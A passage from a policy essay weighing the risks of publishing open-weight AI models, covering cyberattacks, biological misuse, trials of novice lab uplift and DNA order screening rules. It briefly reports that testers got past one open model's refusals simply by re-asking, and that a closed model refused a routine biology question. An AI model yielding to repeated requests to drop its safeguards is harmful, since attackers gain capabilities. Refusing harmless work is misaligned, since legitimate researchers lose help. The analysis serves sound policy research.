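If a developer publishes a strong model's weights without warning, attackers and defenders get the model on the same day. An attacker can start searching for flaws that evening, while a large company may need weeks to install a patch. If the company gets the model weeks before release, it can start finding and patching flaws before attackers have the model.

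Glasswing had only about 200 partners by June, and Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need such tools. When Apple or Mozilla repairs a flaw, everyone who updates their software benefits, but those updates won't fix a town council's badly configured network. The council needs a tool it can afford and is allowed to use, and an open model may be the only one.

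Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that defenders have historically gained more than attackers from automated tools for finding flaws, because defenders knew their own systems and could test them freely. These tools have outperformed people for years, and anyone could download them. In their 2026 essay, the two concede that earlier changes were painful and that for a time teenagers could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. This history is good evidence that defenders tend to catch up, but weaker evidence that publishing a model before they do is harmless.

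The best example in favour of open weights is Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in. Guardrails on closed models blocked the work, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. These were weaker than the best closed models at the time, which suggests that defenders don't always need the strongest model, but they do need one that will answer during an emergency. The attack came from agents running on closed models, so restricting open ones would not have prevented it.

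The case doesn't settle whether defenders need open weights, because the obstacle was a filter, and a closed model without it could presumably have helped too. Anthropic has a programme that lets verified security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. If every likely victim joined such a programme in advance, defenders would have less need of open models in an emergency. But small organisations rarely apply for special access before anything has gone wrong. A developer can also change who qualifies, whereas a victim can run an open model on its own computers without anyone's approval.

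Attackers benefit from the same freedom. AISI met few refusals from the open models it tested, and got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals by asking again. Whether openness favours defenders therefore depends mostly on how quickly they can fix the flaws a model finds. Open access probably helps defenders when the target is a browser that updates itself and attackers when it is an old hospital system, and the same published model can be used on both.

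### How to tell whether defences are keeping pace

The most direct evidence of whether defenders are adapting would come from testing each new open model on real systems when it is released. Independent testers could run it on the current versions of common software and, with permission, on a sample of hospital, school and council networks. Adaptation would be working if the model found few serious flaws that defenders hadn't already repaired. If new models broke into a similar share of the networks every year, adaptation would be failing in those organisations, however many flaws Glasswing's partners had fixed. Simulated networks can't replace these tests because they don't show how well real organisations maintain their systems.

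Someone should also measure how long organisations take to install a repair, counting from the day a model first finds the flaw. The measure should focus on the slowest tenth, because an average would hide the organisations most at risk. If they need nine months and open models catch up with closed ones in six, they are exposed for three months to attackers who can find the flaw with an open model.

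Records of actual attacks are harder to interpret. VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 vulnerabilities it traced to Anthropic. That might mean the repairs came in time, the flaws were of little use to criminals, or victims hadn't noticed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but doesn't name the models the attackers used. Investigators could help by publishing the names of any models they find on seized computers.

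A rise in total damage from hacking would be a bad sign even if nobody could trace it to open models, although closed models and ordinary tools could also cause it. A fall would be more encouraging if damage also fell at the organisations slowest to update their software.

If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one could match the results on AISI's hardened network in the first half of 2027. Defenders know roughly what such a model could do, and can check beforehand how many of their networks it would get into. A developer could make that check a condition of publication, and withhold the weights until, say, nine in ten vulnerable systems have received the repairs that a comparable closed model prompted. The developer would have to exclude from that count machines that nobody will ever update, or it could never publish, and it would need a separate plan to protect them.

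## Biological misuse and the screening of DNA orders

Biology is the hardest case for a policy that waits for evidence of harm, because a single successful attack could kill a great many people before a vaccine reached them. A software company can repair a flaw with an update that protects everyone who installs it, sometimes within days. Protecting people from a new disease takes much longer, because someone has to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of people. Even if the model used in an attack were closed, withdrawing it afterward would not help people already infected.

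### Why attackers may gain more than defenders

Amodei made this argument in his July 2026 statement for Anthropic. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". He compares that defence to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised a vaccine in record time that December, but most people worldwide still waited until 2021 or later for a dose.

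When a model reports a flaw in a browser, the browser's maker can use the report to fix it. Knowing how a virus infects people helps scientists design a vaccine, but that knowledge doesn't make anyone immune. AI may speed up the design, but it can do much less to speed up clinical trials, manufacturing and delivery.

Evidence of an attack may also be slow to emerge. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes the 1979 anthrax outbreak that killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed contaminated meat, but investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found a line running downwind from a military plant, which had accidentally released the anthrax. If a government can hide the cause of an outbreak that size, it could be very hard to show that a private copy of an open model had contributed to another outbreak.

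Even a small biological attack is expensive. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 Americans and killed five. In response, 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics, and decontaminating postal buildings cost over $200 million. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so a contagious disease could do far more damage.

In the earlier worked example, the harm to society from a hidden danger was H = 400, and publishing at once was better only if m × s was below 0.3. If H were ten times as large, that limit would fall to 0.03. Anyone who wanted to publish a model with dangerous biological skills would then have to show that the release adds very little, or that other barriers would stop nearly all the harm.

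### Barriers outside the model

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that the main obstacle is carrying out the instructions, which scientists have published for decades. Laboratory skill, like skill in plumbing or surgery, comes from practice under a mentor. Even moving small amounts of liquid accurately can take students more than 50 attempts. On this view, a model that finds and explains information faster helps only with the easier part of the work.

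In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale similarly says that moving from theory to practice requires working out why a delicate procedure failed and what to change next time, which textbooks don't teach well.

Scientists at SecureBio, the non-profit that tested gpt-oss, think people rely too much on this barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, write that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The barrier also does not stop someone who already has the training.

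Automation may lower the barrier further. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures and reduced the ingredient cost of a standard protein from $698 to $422 a gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running. A company that offers such a service could also create a new chokepoint by checking its customers.

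### The novice trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether models help. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together imitate the work of producing a virus. The people who judged the results didn't know which participants had used the models.

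Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), so the models made no detectable difference to the main result. They may have helped with growing cells, which 68.8% of people with models managed, against 55.3% of the others. People with models also got further on average, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

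Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered people, had no effect, or more than doubled their chance of success. For the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the internet group's 6.6% success rate, that gives a rate of about 9% with AI, with a plausible range of 5% to 16%.

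The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the tasks were much harder than expected. With so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks, but it doesn't show that the models gave no help.

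The trial also leaves out parts of the problem. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials, which made their task easier than a criminal's. But they couldn't ask other people for help or study between sessions, as a criminal could. The trial also didn't cover trained biologists, who are better at spotting a wrong answer.

The developers' safety classifiers were off during the trial, so the participants worked in conditions closer to those of someone running a private copy of an open model. One of the models they used was o3, which the retrained gpt-oss roughly matched on SecureBio's written tests. The trial is therefore a fair guide to how much the best open models of August 2025 could help a novice, but it is of little use for judging the stronger ones published since.

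The reason the novices failed also matters, because if they lacked practice, a better model might not have helped much. Joe Torres, one of the trial's researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and the research organisation RAND then reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that wrong advice was frequent, so lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only barrier. They also show that advice became more accurate between the mid-2025 models and those of 2026. These findings make the trial less reassuring, since developers can correct wrong advice much faster than a novice can acquire years of practice. But more accurate advice might still not lead to more successful experiments.

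Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices only at a computer. On one set of difficult troubleshooting questions about viruses, novices with models scored 28%, while experts without them averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times. The latest models alone scored 55% to 61%, about twice as high as the novices who used models. Only ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests, and answering questions isn't laboratory work. Even so, the gap suggests that novices could gain a lot by learning to use models well, even if the models don't improve.

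### Who checks DNA orders

Many biology laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies online. Screening these orders is the best-known downstream chokepoint in biology.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes order screening from a DNA supplier's point of view. The company compares each order with known pathogens and toxins. If something worrying turns up, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Screening companies have already had to update their software to handle AI-designed sequences.

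American companies have screened DNA orders voluntarily for about two decades. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically and showed that gene synthesis could be misused. Private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s. Many suppliers now follow a shared protocol through an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, but nobody can make the others join. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the business. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (FAI, 2026) describes a June 2026 open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA manufacturers in calling for a legal duty to screen. The AI companies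 have an interest in this solution because it puts most of the work on someone else, but the DNA manufacturers were asking to be regulated themselves.

No reliable public figure exists for how much of the market screens its orders. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, so American rules alone leave out a large part of the industry. It also warns that a single lax supplier can undo the screening done by all the others.

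Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work in this field, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those recognise the danger, 72% would stop a dangerous order. In the worked example, that would reduce s to 0.28 for a customer who picked a supplier at random. With H ten times as large, publishing at once would then be better only if m were below about 0.11. Determined criminals won't choose at random, so the true s would be higher.

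For this reason, Sentinel Bio also wants policies and company disclosures to leave criminals unsure which suppliers might accept a dangerous order. That is sensible, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether screening works. Government testers could still measure coverage confidentially and publish only the overall result.

Benchtop synthesisers create a separate gap because they make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. Manufacturers can build in a check that blocks unauthorised jobs, but older machines without one are, like published weights, already in other people's hands. Monrad and colleagues consider it essential to secure these machines, but as far as they can tell, nobody works on this full-time.

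### Which rules apply

| Place | Position at the end of 2026 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal policy | Issued on 5 November 2026, with full force due in October 2027 | Recipients of federal money for the life sciences, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| United States, bills in Congress | Not passed | Nobody yet |
| Britain | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | Nobody |
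| European Union | Binding rules proposed in December 2025 as part of a biotechnology law | Nobody yet |

The American policy replaces an April 2024 framework that also applied through research funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records that President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace the earlier framework. They finished 15 months after the order's deadline.

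NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal funding must now buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years. New benchtop machines must block any job that approved software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

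Those penalties are serious, but the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but those with only privately funded customers have little reason to start screening. The people most likely to look for a lax supplier are therefore among those the policy affects least.

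王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for so much work in so little time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, also cited in the article, pointed out that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but doesn't require it.

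Congress could close part of the gap. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* summarises the Senate bill, which would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis companies screen their orders and customers, regardless of who funds the research. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill early in 2027 and have binding rules issued within a year of enactment. Even on that schedule, the US would have no general screening requirement until about early 2028.

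Neither Britain nor the EU appears to have had a binding general duty to screen DNA orders in force by the end of 2026. American rules may still have some effect there. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep selling to American customers. Large exporters could respond this way, but suppliers with only local customers would not have this incentive.

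China has a similar interest in preventing an epidemic. ChinaTalk proposes adding screening to the US–China talks on AI because it places little burden on AI developers and is relatively easy to verify. Amodei also thinks limited cooperation with China against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible. An agreement with China would probably increase screening coverage more than stricter rules in a country where the main suppliers already screen.

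### Detection, vaccines and protective equipment

Screening can't stop every attack, and it does nothing about natural epidemics. Gronvall calls it one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. These defences work whether a disease is natural or deliberate, so the spending is useful even if nobody misuses a model.

Detecting an outbreak early gives health officials more time for every other response. If cases of a new disease doubled every five days, a hypothetical rate, officials who noticed it 15 days earlier would face an eighth as many cases. Regular testing of sewage and hospital patients can provide that warning, but only if laboratories are running the tests before the outbreak starts.

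Vaccines against a new disease take longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines took eleven months to go from genetic sequence to authorisation, and in 2021 the G7 countries backed a target of 100 days. If cases kept doubling every five days, they would double 20 times in 100 days, increasing about a million-fold. Isolation and changes in behaviour would slow a real epidemic long before that, but the potential for such rapid growth means that even a very fast vaccine can't be the only defence.

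Masks, respirators and better ventilation can help before anyone has identified the disease, at least if it spreads through the air. Governments can buy stockpiles in advance, so this is the one major defence that could be ready on the first day. How long the preparation takes depends mainly on money and factory capacity. Many hospitals ran short of protective equipment in early 2020 because they hadn't prepared, and new factories couldn't make up the shortage immediately.

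Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to speed up work on vaccines and medicines and to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Its research may help eventually, but it can't supply hospitals with respirators by next winter.

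### Whether defences can arrive before open models do

Bengio and colleagues report that several closed developers added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out, through testing, that their models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. Open models have probably passed that level of capability already, since gpt-oss came out only about four months after o3, and stronger open models have followed.

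There is little evidence about the gap in biology since then. In September 2026, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* compared models on a routine research question about preparing patient samples. An expert scored the open models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro at 85% and the closed Claude Opus 5 at 75%, while Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question scored by one expert can't establish a ranking, but the comparison gives no reason to think open models are years behind. It also shows why legitimate biologists value models that don't refuse harmless questions about their work.

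Open genome models are not trailing closed ones. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used two genome models, Evo 1 and the open Evo 2, to design 16 working viruses. The viruses infect bacteria, and making them still took skilled laboratory work. But officials can't rely on closed models in this field for the early warning that NTIA wanted.

It would be more worrying if a model could reliably help many novices complete the laboratory work. Nobody has publicly shown that any model, open or closed, can do this. If a closed model could do it in mid-2027 and open ones followed six months later, American grant recipients would by then have to buy from suppliers that screen orders. But the rest of the American market might still lack rules, old benchtop machines would still be in use, and Sentinel Bio's targets for the whole industry would be two years away. Larger stockpiles of protective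 equipment could be ready by then if governments ordered them now.

The defences are therefore likely to be only partly in place, and their slow progress is a reason for doubt. The new screening policy will take full effect 29 months after Trump's order. Open models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, and nothing suggests that the gap in biology is several times longer. Even Monrad and colleagues, who are optimistic about screening, accept that technical progress could make it less robust than they had hoped.

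This is a strong argument for keeping a model's weights closed until the missing defences exist, if the model clearly improved novices' results in the laboratory. It is much weaker against open models in general, most of which have no unusual biological skills. Telling the two kinds of model apart requires laboratory trials, which are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished their experiment in August 2025 and published it the following February, by which time developers had released newer models. To learn in time whether the open models that follow a new closed model are safe to publish, researchers would have to start the next trial as soon as the closed model appeared and publish results within weeks.
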